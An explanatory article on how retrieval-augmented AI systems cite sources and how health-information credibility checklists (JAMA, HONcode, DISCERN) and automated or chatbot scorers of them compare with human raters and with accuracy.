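# Teaching retrieval-augmented models to judge the credibility of the sources they cite

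## How a retrieval-augmented model finds, reads and cites sources

A retrieval-augmented model is a language model that answers a question using documents from a search, usually with links to some of them. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), gives the model access to information newer or more specialised than its training data, and gives readers sources to check. Google's AI Overview, which its Gemini model writes above the ordinary search results, is probably the most widely seen example. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and other chatbots also search the web and cite pages.

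A search on a medical question may return a hospital's patient guide, a supplement shop's blog and an anonymous forum thread, all on the right topic. The system now does much of the choosing among them that the person searching used to do, and researchers have begun to test whether a model can learn to do it well. Much of their work uses health questions, because published checklists for judging health information go back to the 1990s and a wrong answer can injure someone.

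### From question to cited answer

Suppose a parent types "will antibiotics help my daughter's cold?" Part of the work is already done by then. In the indexing stage that Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, describe, the system cuts web pages, PDFs and other files into chunks, turns each chunk into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its content) and stores the vectors in a database. When the question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and fetches the chunks whose vectors lie nearest. If every vector has length one, a standard measure of nearness is the product

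s(x, d) = E(x) · E(d)

where x is the question, d is a chunk and E is the program that produces the vectors. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Web search engines combine scores like this with other signals, such as matching keywords and the links between sites.

Many systems then rerank the candidates. The first pass has to be fast, so it compares vectors that E produced separately. A reranker is a slower model that takes the question and one passage together and scores how well the passage addresses the question. This is practical for a few dozen candidates, and the system keeps only the best few.

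Those few go into the prompt, the text that the language model receives, next to the parent's question. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, write this step as

y = LM([x, D_x])

where D_x is the set of documents retrieved for the question x, the square brackets join the texts end to end, and y is the answer. The model generates y piece by piece, each piece depending on everything before it. The hospital guide and the forum thread reach it as one run of text, and nothing in the formula ranks one above the other. Any information about who wrote a passage has to come from the passage itself, from a site name that the developer chose to include, or from what the model learned in training. The answer can draw on that training as well. A large model has absorbed a good deal of medicine, and it may answer the parent from memory with the documents sitting unused in the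 prompt.

Some systems have the model write citations as it generates the answer, and others match finished sentences to pages afterwards. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes Google's design as one that should let readers trace every claim to a specific retrieved page. It is harder to establish whether the links record where a claim came from. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that Gemini writes the answer first and finds matching pages later, which its data could not rule out. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points to evidence that chatbots also visit pages they never cite, and cautions against treating the displayed links as a complete record of retrieval.

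### Relevance, credibility, accuracy and grounding

The score s(x, d) depends only on the question and the text of the chunk. "Antibiotics will clear up a cold" and "antibiotics will not clear up a cold" share nearly all their words, and both would score high for the parent's question. Standard retrieval therefore selects for relevance, which carries no information about truth. Some search engines compensate for this; Agnoli and colleagues note that Google's ordinary ranking favours academic and government sites over commercial ones on health topics. But that preference is an addition to relevance, and a developer who builds a system from an index and a language model doesn't get one by default.

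Relevance, credibility, accuracy and grounding are easy to confuse. A page is relevant if it addresses the question, so a forum thread about colds and antibiotics is relevant to a question about treating colds with antibiotics, whatever its posters believe. A source's credibility is how far it deserves belief before anyone has checked its particular claim, and a national health service starts with more of it than an anonymous poster. A statement is accurate if it is true, judged against evidence or expert consensus, so "antibiotics do not treat viral infections" is accurate wherever it appears. A statement is grounded if the page cited for it supports it. In an example of failed grounding from Agnoli and colleagues, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the AI Overview included advice to keep the child awake, although none of the cited pages contained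 that advice.

Relevance and credibility describe a page or the people behind it. Accuracy describes a statement, and grounding describes the fit between a statement and a page. Any one can therefore hold while the other three fail, as in these invented answers to the parent's question about antibiotics:

| The only property present | Page cited | Statement in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | An anonymous forum post asking whether antibiotics help a cold, with no replies | "Antibiotics cure most colds." |
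| Credibility | A national health service's page on flu vaccines | "Antibiotics cure most colds." |
| Accuracy | An anonymous blog post about dog food | "Antibiotics do not work on the viruses that cause colds." |
| Grounding | An anonymous blog post on curing deafness with magnets | "Magnets cure deafness." |

In practice, how well the cited pages support an answer can have little to do with the quality of those pages or the accuracy of the answer. Xu and colleagues broke Google's AI Overviews from March and April 2026 into 98,020 claims and found no support in the cited pages for 11.0% of them. Source quality had little effect on whether claims were supported, which suggests that better sources alone would not fix the grounding. Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians. The correlation between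 an overview's grounding and its score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Overviews with no citations earned 40.4% of the available points, against 39.2% for those with citations. A program judged the grounding, and it agreed with human coders on 81% of a sample. Errors at that rate would weaken the measured correlation, but they would hardly hide a strong one.

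### Page, site and publisher

The word "source" can mean a page, a site or the company that owns the site, and a credibility judgement can apply to any of them. An article on WebMD, for example, is a page with its own author and date. The site is webmd.com, and the company that owns it also runs Medscape, which serves doctors.

Rating whole sites takes little work, since one score covers every page. But it gives a newspaper's sponsored article the same score as its medical reporting, and a prank post the same score as a cardiologist's careful reply on the same forum. Rating pages individually can detect those differences, but it has to rely on what the page displays.

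Whether credibility is scored by site or by page may even reverse a result. Xu and colleagues used a numerical credibility score for each domain (a site's address) and found that the domains cited in AI Overviews were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results. Agnoli and colleagues scored individual pages on six items from two health checklists. On four of the six, the pages cited in overviews did slightly worse than the top five ordinary results. They attribute the disagreement partly to the coarseness of domain scores. That is plausible, but the level of scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the two studies also used very different queries. One used trending searches on every topic, and the other used long health questions. The two levels also overlap. In Agnoli and colleagues' scoring, a page could earn its point for authority either through a named author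 with credentials or simply because a government body or university had published it.

### Who checks the sources now

Xu and colleagues write that for decades Google decided what to surface, "but users chose what to read and whom to trust." An AI Overview makes much of that choice before the user sees anything. Google's overviews reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to Agnoli and colleagues. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of US adults surveyed in August 2026 said they saw AI summaries in search results often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. Another 18% said they saw them sometimes.

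Questions like the parent's are more likely than other searches to bring up an overview. Xu and colleagues got one for 13.7% of the trending searches they tried but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions, and Agnoli and colleagues got one for 96.4% of their health questions. People also ask chatbots such questions directly. In 2026 polling by KFF, a health-policy research organisation, 29% of US adults said they used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that nearly all of those who use chatbots for health information find it at least somewhat helpful.

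People report opening cited pages far more often than browsing records show. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey across several countries, 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often click the links, and 37% said they sometimes do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used software to log 68,879 distinct Google queries by 900 US adults during March 2025. These adults clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI overview. The count covers only the first three links in each overview, so the true figure is probably a little higher, but it would have to be many times higher to match the survey answers.

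They also opened an ordinary result, which offers another way to check an answer, in 8% of visits when an overview appeared, compared with 15% when none did. The overview may not have caused the difference, since questions that trigger one may need less reading. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment that tested this with 1,065 people in the United States, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension deleted every overview and moved the remaining results up to fill the space, and almost nobody noticed. On searches that would trigger an overview, showing it reduced clicks to outside sites from an average of 0.61 to 0.38 and raised the share of searches ending with no click at all from 54% to 72%. Both groups rated their search experience about the same. In a later summary of the experiment, Agarwal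 and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8% and report that citations inside overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks.

Chatbot users seem little different, although the evidence is thin. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with that instruction, the students clicked on about 12% of the references in ChatGPT, the system where they engaged most, and hovered over about 22%. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. People trust a model's answer more when it carries citations, according to Ding and colleagues (2025), as cited by Agnoli and colleagues, so citations can raise confidence even if nobody opens them.

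This will probably go further. Google announced in 2026 that AI Mode, its conversational search, had passed 1 billion monthly users, as Search Engine Land reported. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group of participants to AI Mode for every search, and those who stuck with it clicked through to publishers much less than the control group. But many in the AI Mode group dropped out or found ways around the extension, so the comparison is only suggestive.

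### Where a judgement of credibility can enter

If readers seldom weigh the sources, the system has to, and a developer can build that in at five points.

Developers can first screen sources for credibility when they choose which documents the model can search. Indexing only vetted medical sites keeps out supplement shops, but leaves the model with nothing to retrieve on questions those sites don't cover. Vetting a site also doesn't keep out its outdated pages.

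The system then ranks the candidate pages and puts the top few in the prompt. Adding a credibility score to the relevance score moves better sources into those few places. This doesn't help when none of the candidates is good, and it doesn't affect how the model uses the pages in its prompt.

A developer can also label the documents in the prompt. In Pan and colleagues' notation the step becomes

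y = LM([x, {[c_i, d_i]}])

where each document d_i now carries a credibility level c_i, such as high, medium or low. When the hospital guide and the forum thread contradict each other, the labels give the model a reason to prefer one. They are useless if the model ignores them, and Pan and colleagues found in 2024 that even the advanced models of the time responded only weakly to such labels without special training.

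Training can teach a model to use credibility labels, or to judge unlabelled pages from their content and origin. But the model may learn a shortcut, relying on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in the training examples even where that feature is irrelevant. What a model learns also depends on what the labels measured. Pan and colleagues derived their training labels from relevance scores, so their models were trained to follow labels rather than to recognise credible sources.

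Choosing citations is the system's last chance to consider credibility. For each statement, it can look for the most credible supporting page, which makes the answer easier for a careful reader to check. This doesn't change the statement, so advice that came from the forum thread could end up with a link to the hospital's page.

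## Health-information quality criteria and how programs score pages on them

Screening, ranking and labelling sources all depend on a rating of each page or site. For health information, developers can start from published checklists, known as quality criteria. People first applied these by hand, one page at a time. Researchers later trained programs to do the checking, and some have now asked a chatbot for the score instead.

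### Three checklists from the 1990s

The shortest checklist is a set of four benchmarks that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published in 1997. Authorship means the page names its author and gives the author's credentials. Attribution means it lists its sources. Disclosure means readers can find out who owns and sponsors the site and what conflicts of interest they have. Currency means the page shows when it was posted or updated. A rater gives one point for each benchmark the page meets, for a score between 0 and 4. *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information* (Srinivasan, Baskaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this method.

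The HONcode covers whole websites. It comes from the Health On the Net Foundation, a Swiss organisation, and the version in Health On the Net's *The HONcode in brief*, dated April 1997, has eight principles:

1. Authority: medically qualified people give the advice, or a clear statement warns that they don't.
2. Complementarity: the information supports a patient's relationship with a doctor and doesn't replace it.
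3. Privacy: the site keeps visitors' personal data confidential.
4. Attribution: pages refer to their sources where appropriate and show the date of the last change.
5. Justifiability: appropriate, balanced evidence backs any claim about what a treatment or product does.
6. Transparency: the presentation is clear, and visitors can find a contact address.
7. Financial disclosure: the site identifies its funders.
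8. Advertising policy: the site declares any advertising income and keeps adverts visibly apart from its own material.

For many years the foundation also certified sites. An owner applied, a reviewer checked the pages for evidence of each principle, and a site that passed could display a badge. Because owners had to apply, readers could infer very little from a missing badge. The scheme has since closed. The Australasian Menopause Society's *HON Affiliation* page records 17 years of accreditation, up to the foundation's announcement in September 2022 that it was closing. Cherian (2023), in *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued'*, quotes a notice that gave the final date as December 15, 2022. The society still offers its last certificate for download and states that it follows the principles, which may well be true, but the foundation no longer checks. A program that treats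 the badge as a sign of credibility now relies on reviews that are about four years old at best.

DISCERN is longer and has a narrower purpose, judging written information about treatment choices. Researchers at Oxford, funded by Britain's National Health Service, designed it so that people with no medical training could use it. It has 15 questions and an overall rating, each on a scale from 1 to 5, so the total runs from 16 to 80. According to the University of Oxford's *Quick reference guide to the DISCERN criteria*, the first eight questions are whether the publication has explicit aims, achieves them, is relevant to its readers, makes its sources clear, makes its dates clear, is balanced, lists further sources and acknowledges uncertainty. The other seven cover how treatment works, its benefits, its risks, what would happen without it, its effect on quality of life, whether there are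 other options, and support for deciding jointly with a doctor.

The scale leaves much to the rater's judgement. The notes to question 5 of the University of Oxford's *DISCERN Questionnaire* list the dates to look for: those of the main sources, any revision and publication. A page must give dates for its main sources to earn the full score of 5, so "last reviewed in May 2026" is not enough.

Because the full questionnaire takes time to fill in, researchers have looked for a shorter one. Brief DISCERN keeps six questions: sources (4), date (5), how treatment works (9), benefits (10), risks (11) and quality of life (13). *AutoDiscern* (Kinkead, Allam and Krauthammer, 2020) cites evidence that these six capture quality as reliably as the full set, but the University of Oxford instructs raters to use DISCERN whole and never separate the questions. Both positions are reasonable. Six questions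 may rank a batch of pages in much the same order as fifteen, but the short form omits balance and uncertainty, the questions that come closest to asking whether a page gives a fair account of the evidence.

### Judging the publisher instead

In 2021 a panel of US experts tried rating publishers. Their paper, the National Academy of Medicine's *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media*, defines a credible source as one that is likely to offer high-quality information and has processes to reduce conflicts of interest and promote transparency and accountability. The panel's three principles are that sources should be science-based, objective, and transparent and accountable. The principles are divided into 19 attributes, such as citing evidence, using peer review, staying independent of funders, separating lobbying from health information, and publishing corrections.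 The Council of Medical Specialty Societies' *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media* (2022) reproduces the attributes.

Members of the public who commented on the project wanted a simple rating system. The panel refused because the attributes are not equally important, and recommended looking for "a preponderance" of them, with no numerical threshold. This is sensible advice for a person, but it is hard to program without a number or at least a rule. As a shortcut, the panel allowed platforms to presume that accredited hospitals and universities, journals in the US medical index MEDLINE, and government bodies are credible, since all have come under some outside scrutiny. Platforms can then check them further later.

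The panel acknowledged the weakness of this presumption. Accreditation shows that a hospital meets hospital standards, but the accreditors may not have read its website. The World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were both slow to acknowledge airborne transmission of COVID-19. The panel therefore called a source's credibility an indicator of quality but "by no means a guarantee", asked for separate checks of content, and advised platforms not to label any source "credible" or "non-credible". A factual description such as "accredited health care organization" would let viewers draw their own conclusions.

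YouTube sponsored the work, at a cost of $100,000 according to the Council of Medical Specialty Societies, but its staff attended only the first hour of the panel's first meeting. The paper is not an official recommendation of the academy. YouTube used the paper's principles to decide which channels get a label under their health videos describing the source. It also gathers videos from approved channels on a separate shelf in its search results. At first only organisations qualified, but Olsen's *YouTube expands credible health information labels to providers* reports that YouTube later extended eligibility to individual licensed professionals. By then, the council's 2022 draft had adapted the academy's attributes for individuals and companies and added a principle on inclusion and equity.

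YouTube turns broad principles into eligibility rules that it can apply to a great many channels. In the countries where the scheme runs, it accepts accredited hospitals and government bodies without an application. Other channels must apply and have a licensed doctor, nurse, psychologist, therapist or social worker, and a contractor verifies the licence. Drug companies, health insurers and makers of medical devices can't apply. Applicants only have to attest that they follow the principles on sharing health information. They also need more than 1,500 hours of public viewing in the past year, or 1.5 million views of short videos in 90 days. A careful doctor with too small an audience is therefore ineligible, even though none of the academy's 19 attributes concerns popularity.

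### What a checker has to know

Some criteria can be checked from the page alone, others require searching the rest of the site, and a few require medical knowledge. The table groups them accordingly. For the HONcode, the division between page and site follows *Automated Credibility Assessment of Web-Based Health Information Considering Health on the Net* (Bayani, Ayotte and Nikiema, 2023).

| Checklist | Checkable on the page | Checkable on the site | Needs medical knowledge |
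|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA benchmarks | Authorship, attribution, currency | Disclosure | None |
| HONcode | Authority, complementarity, attribution, references for claims (part of justifiability) | Privacy, transparency, financial disclosure, advertising policy | Balanced evidence (the rest of justifiability) |
| DISCERN | Aims, relevance, sources, date, further sources, uncertainty, and whether the page covers each of the seven treatment topics | None | Balance |
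| National Academy of Medicine | Citations, date, limits of current knowledge, use of several sources | Peer review, corrections, conflicts of interest, independence from funders, lobbying | Subject expertise, agreement with the best evidence |

DISCERN's place in the last column is debatable, because its designers expected lay readers to rate balance too, and lay readers can recognise a sales pitch. But a page that omits the best-supported treatment looks balanced to a reader who has never heard of it. Another of the academy's attributes is that a credible source links to other credible sources and receives links from them. It doesn't fit the table, because a checker has to look at other sites and already know which are credible.

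Most of the items that are easy to check concern whether a page includes certain information. A page passes DISCERN's question on risks if it describes risks, even inaccurately. People without medical training can therefore use the criteria, which are also attractive to automate because finding a list of side effects is much easier than checking its accuracy. High-scoring pages may still be more accurate on average, but the scoring does not ensure this.

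### Three pages about a fever

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a fever in a two-year-old, and a search returns three pages (all invented). Page A is from a public health service, which advises that a fever doesn't always need treatment, that paracetamol or ibuprofen can help a child who is distressed, and that a child shouldn't have aspirin unless a doctor prescribes it. The page lists no author or references, but it shows the date of its last review, and a line at the bottom identifies the government as owner and funder.

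Page B, from a commercial health publisher, gives the same advice under a paediatrician's name, with references, a date and a statement about advertisers. Page C, from a supplement company, recommends the company's vitamin drops instead of paracetamol and falsely promises that they cure a fever overnight. It also has a doctor's name, a list of journal articles, a recent date and a notice that the company makes the drops.

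| JAMA benchmark | A: public health service | B: commercial publisher | C: supplement seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disclosure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Currency | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | **2 of 4** | **4 of 4** | **4 of 4** |
| Advice accurate? | Yes | Yes | No |

On the benchmarks, the supplement seller scores the same as the paediatrician and higher than the health service. Page A loses two points because its publisher doesn't print bylines or references, even if a team of clinicians wrote and checked every line. If a developer used this score to rank the three pages, and all were equally relevant, page A would come last.

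Changing the checklist helps in part. A HONcode reviewer with medical training could fail page C on justifiability because the evidence for the drops is neither appropriate nor balanced, though a program that only looked for references would pass it. The academy's shortcut of presuming that government bodies are credible helps page A, but the 2021 paper doesn't cover companies, so it can't be used to choose between B and C. Agnoli and colleagues' scoring would also give A the authorship point because it is a government page.

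### Training programs to find the markers

The Health On the Net Foundation had a practical reason to automate its checks, because its reviewers certified sites by hand and later reassessed them. *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection* (Boyer and Dolamic, 2015) describes a system trained on passages the foundation had saved whenever a reviewer found evidence for a principle. The number of training passages ranged from 872 for justifiability to 2,861 for contact details. The researchers split attribution into references and dates, which gave nine criteria, and trained a separate classifier for each.

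The classifiers were of a simple kind called naive Bayes, which estimates from the words in a text which label is most probable and treats each word as independent evidence. Each word had a weight

w = t × log(N / D)

where t is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of documents in the collection and D is the number that contain the word. A word found in every document gets a weight of log 1, or zero, while a rarer word such as "cookies" can count heavily towards privacy. One version of the system also adjusted the weights for the length of the text.

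To test the program, Boyer and Dolamic had a senior reviewer assess 27 English-language sites, some certified, some likely to pass and some likely to fail. Precision is the share of the program's detections that were right, and recall is the share of sites passed by the reviewer that the program also passed. The last column of the table shows how well three senior reviewers agreed when they assessed 36 sites in a separate exercise. Agreement is given as a kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

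| Criterion | Program's precision | Program's recall | Agreement among reviewers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Complementarity | 1.00 | 0.19 | −0.11 |
| Privacy | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| References | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Date | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Justifiability | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Contact details | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Financial disclosure | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
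| Advertising policy | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

These figures are for the version that adjusted for length. The program was usually right when it reported a marker, but it missed many. It missed three-quarters of the dates, partly because it discarded numerals before classifying the text, which removed dates written only in numerals, such as "07/07/2012". Classifying one sentence at a time instead of a whole page raised recall for dates to 0.95, although precision fell to 0.77. Justifiability was harder to detect. Only six of the 27 sites met that criterion, and most of the program's detections were false alarms.

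The reviewers' own disagreements limit what any program can achieve here. On complementarity they agreed 80% of the time and still got a kappa below zero. The formula is

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement that chance would produce. A kappa of −0.11 with 80% observed agreement means that chance alone would have produced about 82%. That happens when roughly nine ratings in ten are the same, as they are when nearly every site carries a line telling visitors to see a doctor. The reviewers almost always passed sites on this criterion, and they didn't agree on which were the exceptions.

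Kinkead and colleagues also had trouble with disagreement between raters when they used Brief DISCERN. Two master's students trained for two months and then scored 269 web pages about treatments for breast cancer, arthritis and depression. The students disagreed too often about question 13, on quality of life, so the researchers dropped it. For each of the other five questions, the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as a pass and trained a separate model.

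Their design rests on the fact that a few sentences usually settle each question. The pages averaged about 130 sentences, and a single "last reviewed on" line could decide the one about dates. A neural network therefore turned every sentence into a vector, l_i, and gave it a score, s_i, for its bearing on the question. The network converted the scores into weights that add up to one and used them to combine the sentences into one vector, z, for the page:

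α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_k exp(s_k)  and  z = Σ_i α_i l_i

A final step turned z into a probability of passing. Weighting the sentences, a method called attention, gave better results than averaging them equally. It also let the researchers see which sentences the network relied on.

The study's best-known figure is an average accuracy of 81%, compared with 94% for the human raters. On several questions, most pages had the same answer, so a program could score well on those questions by giving every page that answer. The table therefore includes the accuracy of a program that always gives the more common answer to each question, calculated from the pass rates for the three diseases.

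| Brief DISCERN question | Pages that passed | Lazy program | AutoDiscern | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources (4) | 14% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Date (5) | 23% | 77% | 83% | 88% |
| How treatment works (9) | 54% | 54% | 78% | 92% |
| Benefits (10) | 77% | 77% | 77% | 95% |
| Risks (11) | 36% | 64% | 81% | 97% |

AutoDiscern clearly learned something about risks and how treatments work, but on benefits it did no better than the lazy program. The figure for sources understates its performance, because AutoDiscern finds some pages with references and the lazy program never does. Its macro F1, a measure that weights passes and fails equally, is 0.80 out of 1 for sources but only 0.54 for benefits. The human figures are also slightly inflated, because they record how often each rater agreed with the average of both raters' scores, and each rater's own score is half of that average.

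The model can also decline to answer. When it skipped the fifth of pages where it was least confident, its accuracy rose to 86%, which suggests that it would be sensible to have people check those pages. But Kinkead and colleagues mixed the three diseases together in training and testing, so the study doesn't show how well the model would do on other topics, such as childhood fevers.

The sentences with the highest attention weights were mostly the ones a person would choose. For sources, they were journal references. For dates, they included lines such as "Review Date: 6/5/2012", but also "All rights reserved", presumably because a copyright notice tends to come with a year. For risks, they were often headings such as "Side effects", which show that the page has a section about risks but not whether the section is any good.

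This approach can also work for harder criteria. In *Automatically Assessing Quality of Online Health Articles*, Afsana, Kabir and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on 1,720 articles from HealthNewsReview.org, where a team of about 50 reviewers graded health journalism on ten questions. These included whether a story exaggerated a disease and whether it showed an understanding of the quality of the evidence. The classifiers matched the reviewers' verdicts 84% to 90% of the time, depending on the question. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the classifiers were given the article but not the trial behind it, so they can't have judged the evidence as a reviewer would. They must have relied on features of the writing that tended to go with good or bad verdicts.

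### Very high scores on pages already known to be good

In 2023, Bayani and colleagues applied a newer kind of model, BERT, to the HONcode. BERT learns general patterns of English from a large body of text before being trained for a particular task. The researchers started with 538 pages from 43 websites and labelled the sentences in 200 of them by hand. They labelled a sentence "authority" if it said, for example, "medically reviewed by" followed by a doctor's name, "complementarity" if it advised consulting a doctor, "attribution" if it gave the date of the last update, and "justifiability" if it gave references. They labelled all other sentences "neutral".

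Their best models had an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.96 and 1.00. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen sentence of the right kind above a randomly chosen sentence of another kind, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These models recognised the markers far more reliably than the 2015 system did, though on different material.

Real pages are a harder test than the examples behind these figures. The researchers cut their examples down to about 980 of each kind, so four in five sentences were markers. Across all 200 labelled pages, about 12% were. With so many more neutral sentences, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Three reviewers checked 100 of the model's labels on the remaining pages and upheld 88%, which is still good and probably a better guide to how the model would perform in use.

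The choice of websites matters more, because all the pages came from a company that identifies reliable health sites, and all 43 sites had already passed its checks. The study therefore shows that a program can find the markers on good websites, but not whether it would give a poor website a lower score. Page C, with its doctor's name and journal articles, has the kind of sentences that the models learned to recognise.

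The shortage of bad examples also affected training. Bayani and colleagues wanted to catch text that undermines doctors, since advising readers to ignore their doctor is worse than not mentioning doctors. They found so few such sentences that they had GPT-4 write them. The undermining sentences in the test were also machine-written, and the resulting model caught 72% of them.

They also left out the part of justifiability that calls for a balanced description. Their example of an unbalanced one was a page promising to beat diabetes with extreme diets and miracle supplements. They reasoned that recognising this properly means comparing the page with current medical knowledge, which is a job for fact-checking. The only part of the principle left was references, and page C has a list of them.

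For the four site-level principles, the researchers used a program that followed the links from each home page and looked for keywords associated with, for example, a privacy policy. It found the right page 97% of the time for privacy, 82% for contact details, and 51% each for financial disclosure and advertising policy. The researchers counted a failure whenever the program returned no page or an irrelevant one, even if the site had no relevant page to find. Many public and international bodies don't publish a funding page. A low figure can therefore reflect poor searching or missing pages, and the study doesn't separate the two.

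This could distort a credibility score, because a supplement company that writes a paragraph about its sponsors would earn a point that a national health service without one would not. Bayani and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that these two principles may suit private companies better than public bodies. They leave open how to weight the eight principles, so their program detects markers but doesn't produce an overall score.

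### Asking a chatbot for the score

A general-purpose language model can score a page without training examples for the task. A researcher can paste in the page, name the checklist and ask for a score. The model's training data may also have included enough medicine for it to judge whether the page is balanced, which the earlier programs couldn't do. The published comparisons with human raters are few and small, and their results are mixed.

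Arcot, Pondicherry and Chakraborty (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Health Information*, used TikTok videos about irritable bowel syndrome that two physicians had already scored with DISCERN. They transcribed the 69 videos that were still available and had usable speech, and gave the transcripts to ChatGPT 4.0 and Microsoft Copilot with the same instructions each time. The two physicians' scores had a correlation (r) of 0.96 with each other, while their average score correlated at 0.60 with ChatGPT's and 0.65 with Copilot's.

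Those averages combine two groups of videos with very different correlations. For the 43 videos by people without a medical background, the correlations were 0.75 for ChatGPT and 0.69 for Copilot. For the 26 by medical creators, they were 0.30 and 0.31. The second group is small, and the 95% interval around ChatGPT's 0.30 runs from −0.10 to 0.61, so the true agreement could be anywhere from none to moderate. Copilot's scores in particular varied little among the medical creators. The middle half of them spanned a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, compared with 1.1 points for the physicians' scores of the same videos.

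The models' scores may have differed from the physicians' because the models had only the transcripts, while the physicians watched the videos and could see who was speaking, any credentials on screen and any diagrams. If the physicians gave credit for a white coat or a chart, no reader of the transcript could have matched their scores. The set-up suggests this simpler explanation, though Arcot and colleagues think the models may have struggled with technical language. The researchers also ran all the videos through one continuous conversation with each model, so earlier scores may have influenced later ones.

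Srinivasan and colleagues found much weaker agreement between ChatGPT and human raters on ordinary websites. They searched for type 2 diabetes on Google, Yahoo and Bing in December 2025 and kept 75 sites. Three of the researchers scored each site with DISCERN, and ChatGPT scored the same sites. The human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.88 to 0.92. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the human average at 0.20, which is too low to rule out chance with 75 sites.

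ChatGPT also scored the sites higher than the human raters did, with an average of 58.5 out of 80 compared with their 42.6. On the bands that the researchers used, that moves the typical site from "fair" to "good". Subtracting about 16 points from every score would correct the average but leave the ranking unchanged. The low correlation is therefore the serious problem for ranking pages, because it means that ChatGPT put the sites in a substantially different order from the human raters.

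The instructions may explain a good part of this. The researchers gave ChatGPT a web address and asked for a total DISCERN score out of 80. They didn't supply the 15 questions or the rating notes, or ask for a score on each question. They report that ChatGPT analysed the content it could reach through the address, but a total doesn't show how much of a page it read or whether it worked through the questions. Human raters' scores would probably also diverge if they had to give one overall number from memory.

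Neither study is good evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would score pages. Arcot and colleagues used ChatGPT 4.0, and Srinivasan and colleagues don't state which version they used. A fairer test would give a current model the full text of each page and DISCERN's own rating notes, and ask it to score every question and quote the passage behind each score. The quotes would let a researcher see whether a disagreement came from a missed date, a misread passage or a difference in judgment about balance. Health On the Net's reviewers similarly saved an extract for each principle.

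## Whether quality scores predict accurate information

Even a program that scores pages exactly as a trained rater would helps with ranking only if high-scoring pages are more often accurate. Researchers can test this by scoring a set of pages, having clinicians check the medical content separately, and comparing the scores with the clinicians' findings. Hardly anyone did this in the early years of the web. Gagliardi and Jadad (2002), in *Examination of instruments used to rate quality of health information*, counted 98 schemes that had rated health websites over about five years, mostly by awarding badges. They could assess only 11 of the schemes still running, and found no sign that anyone had validated them. Some badges stayed on display after the organisations behind them had disappeared.

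Most of the studies that checked whether quality scores predict accurate information date from 2002 to 2008. The pages they examined have since changed, but the checklists are still in use. *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies* lists DISCERN and the JAMA benchmarks among the most widely used instruments for judging online health information.

### Fever, wrists, breast cancer and herbs

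Fallis and Frické (2002), in *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*, used Yahoo, AltaVista and Google to collect 100 web pages on treating a child's fever at home. They used an instrument built from authoritative medical sources to class each page as more or less accurate. The HONcode logo, an organisation's domain (such as .org) and a copyright notice were associated with accuracy, but a named author was not, even one with medical credentials. Advertising and out-of-date pages, which many guides treat as warning signs, were not associated with inaccuracy.

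*Consumer health information on the Internet about carpal tunnel syndrome*, a follow-up by Frické, Fallis and colleagues (2005), tested 29 possible markers of accuracy on 116 sites about this common nerve problem in the wrist. Orthopaedic surgeons judged the sites' accuracy. Medical credentials again made no difference. The useful markers were an unbiased presentation, many links from other sites, and a high rating on Google's toolbar, which also reflected links. Fallis and Frické had also counted links in their study of fever sites, but links were not among the three markers that went with accuracy in that study.

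Bernstam and colleagues published the best-known negative result in 2008. They ran 15 queries about breast cancer on five search engines, collected 343 pages and recorded which of 15 quality criteria each page met. Two clinicians independently looked for inaccurate statements and found 41, on 18 pages (5.2%). No criterion or combination of criteria reliably identified those pages. The number of criteria a page met correlated weakly with the presence of errors (r = −0.128), accounting for less than 2% of the variation (r² = 0.016).

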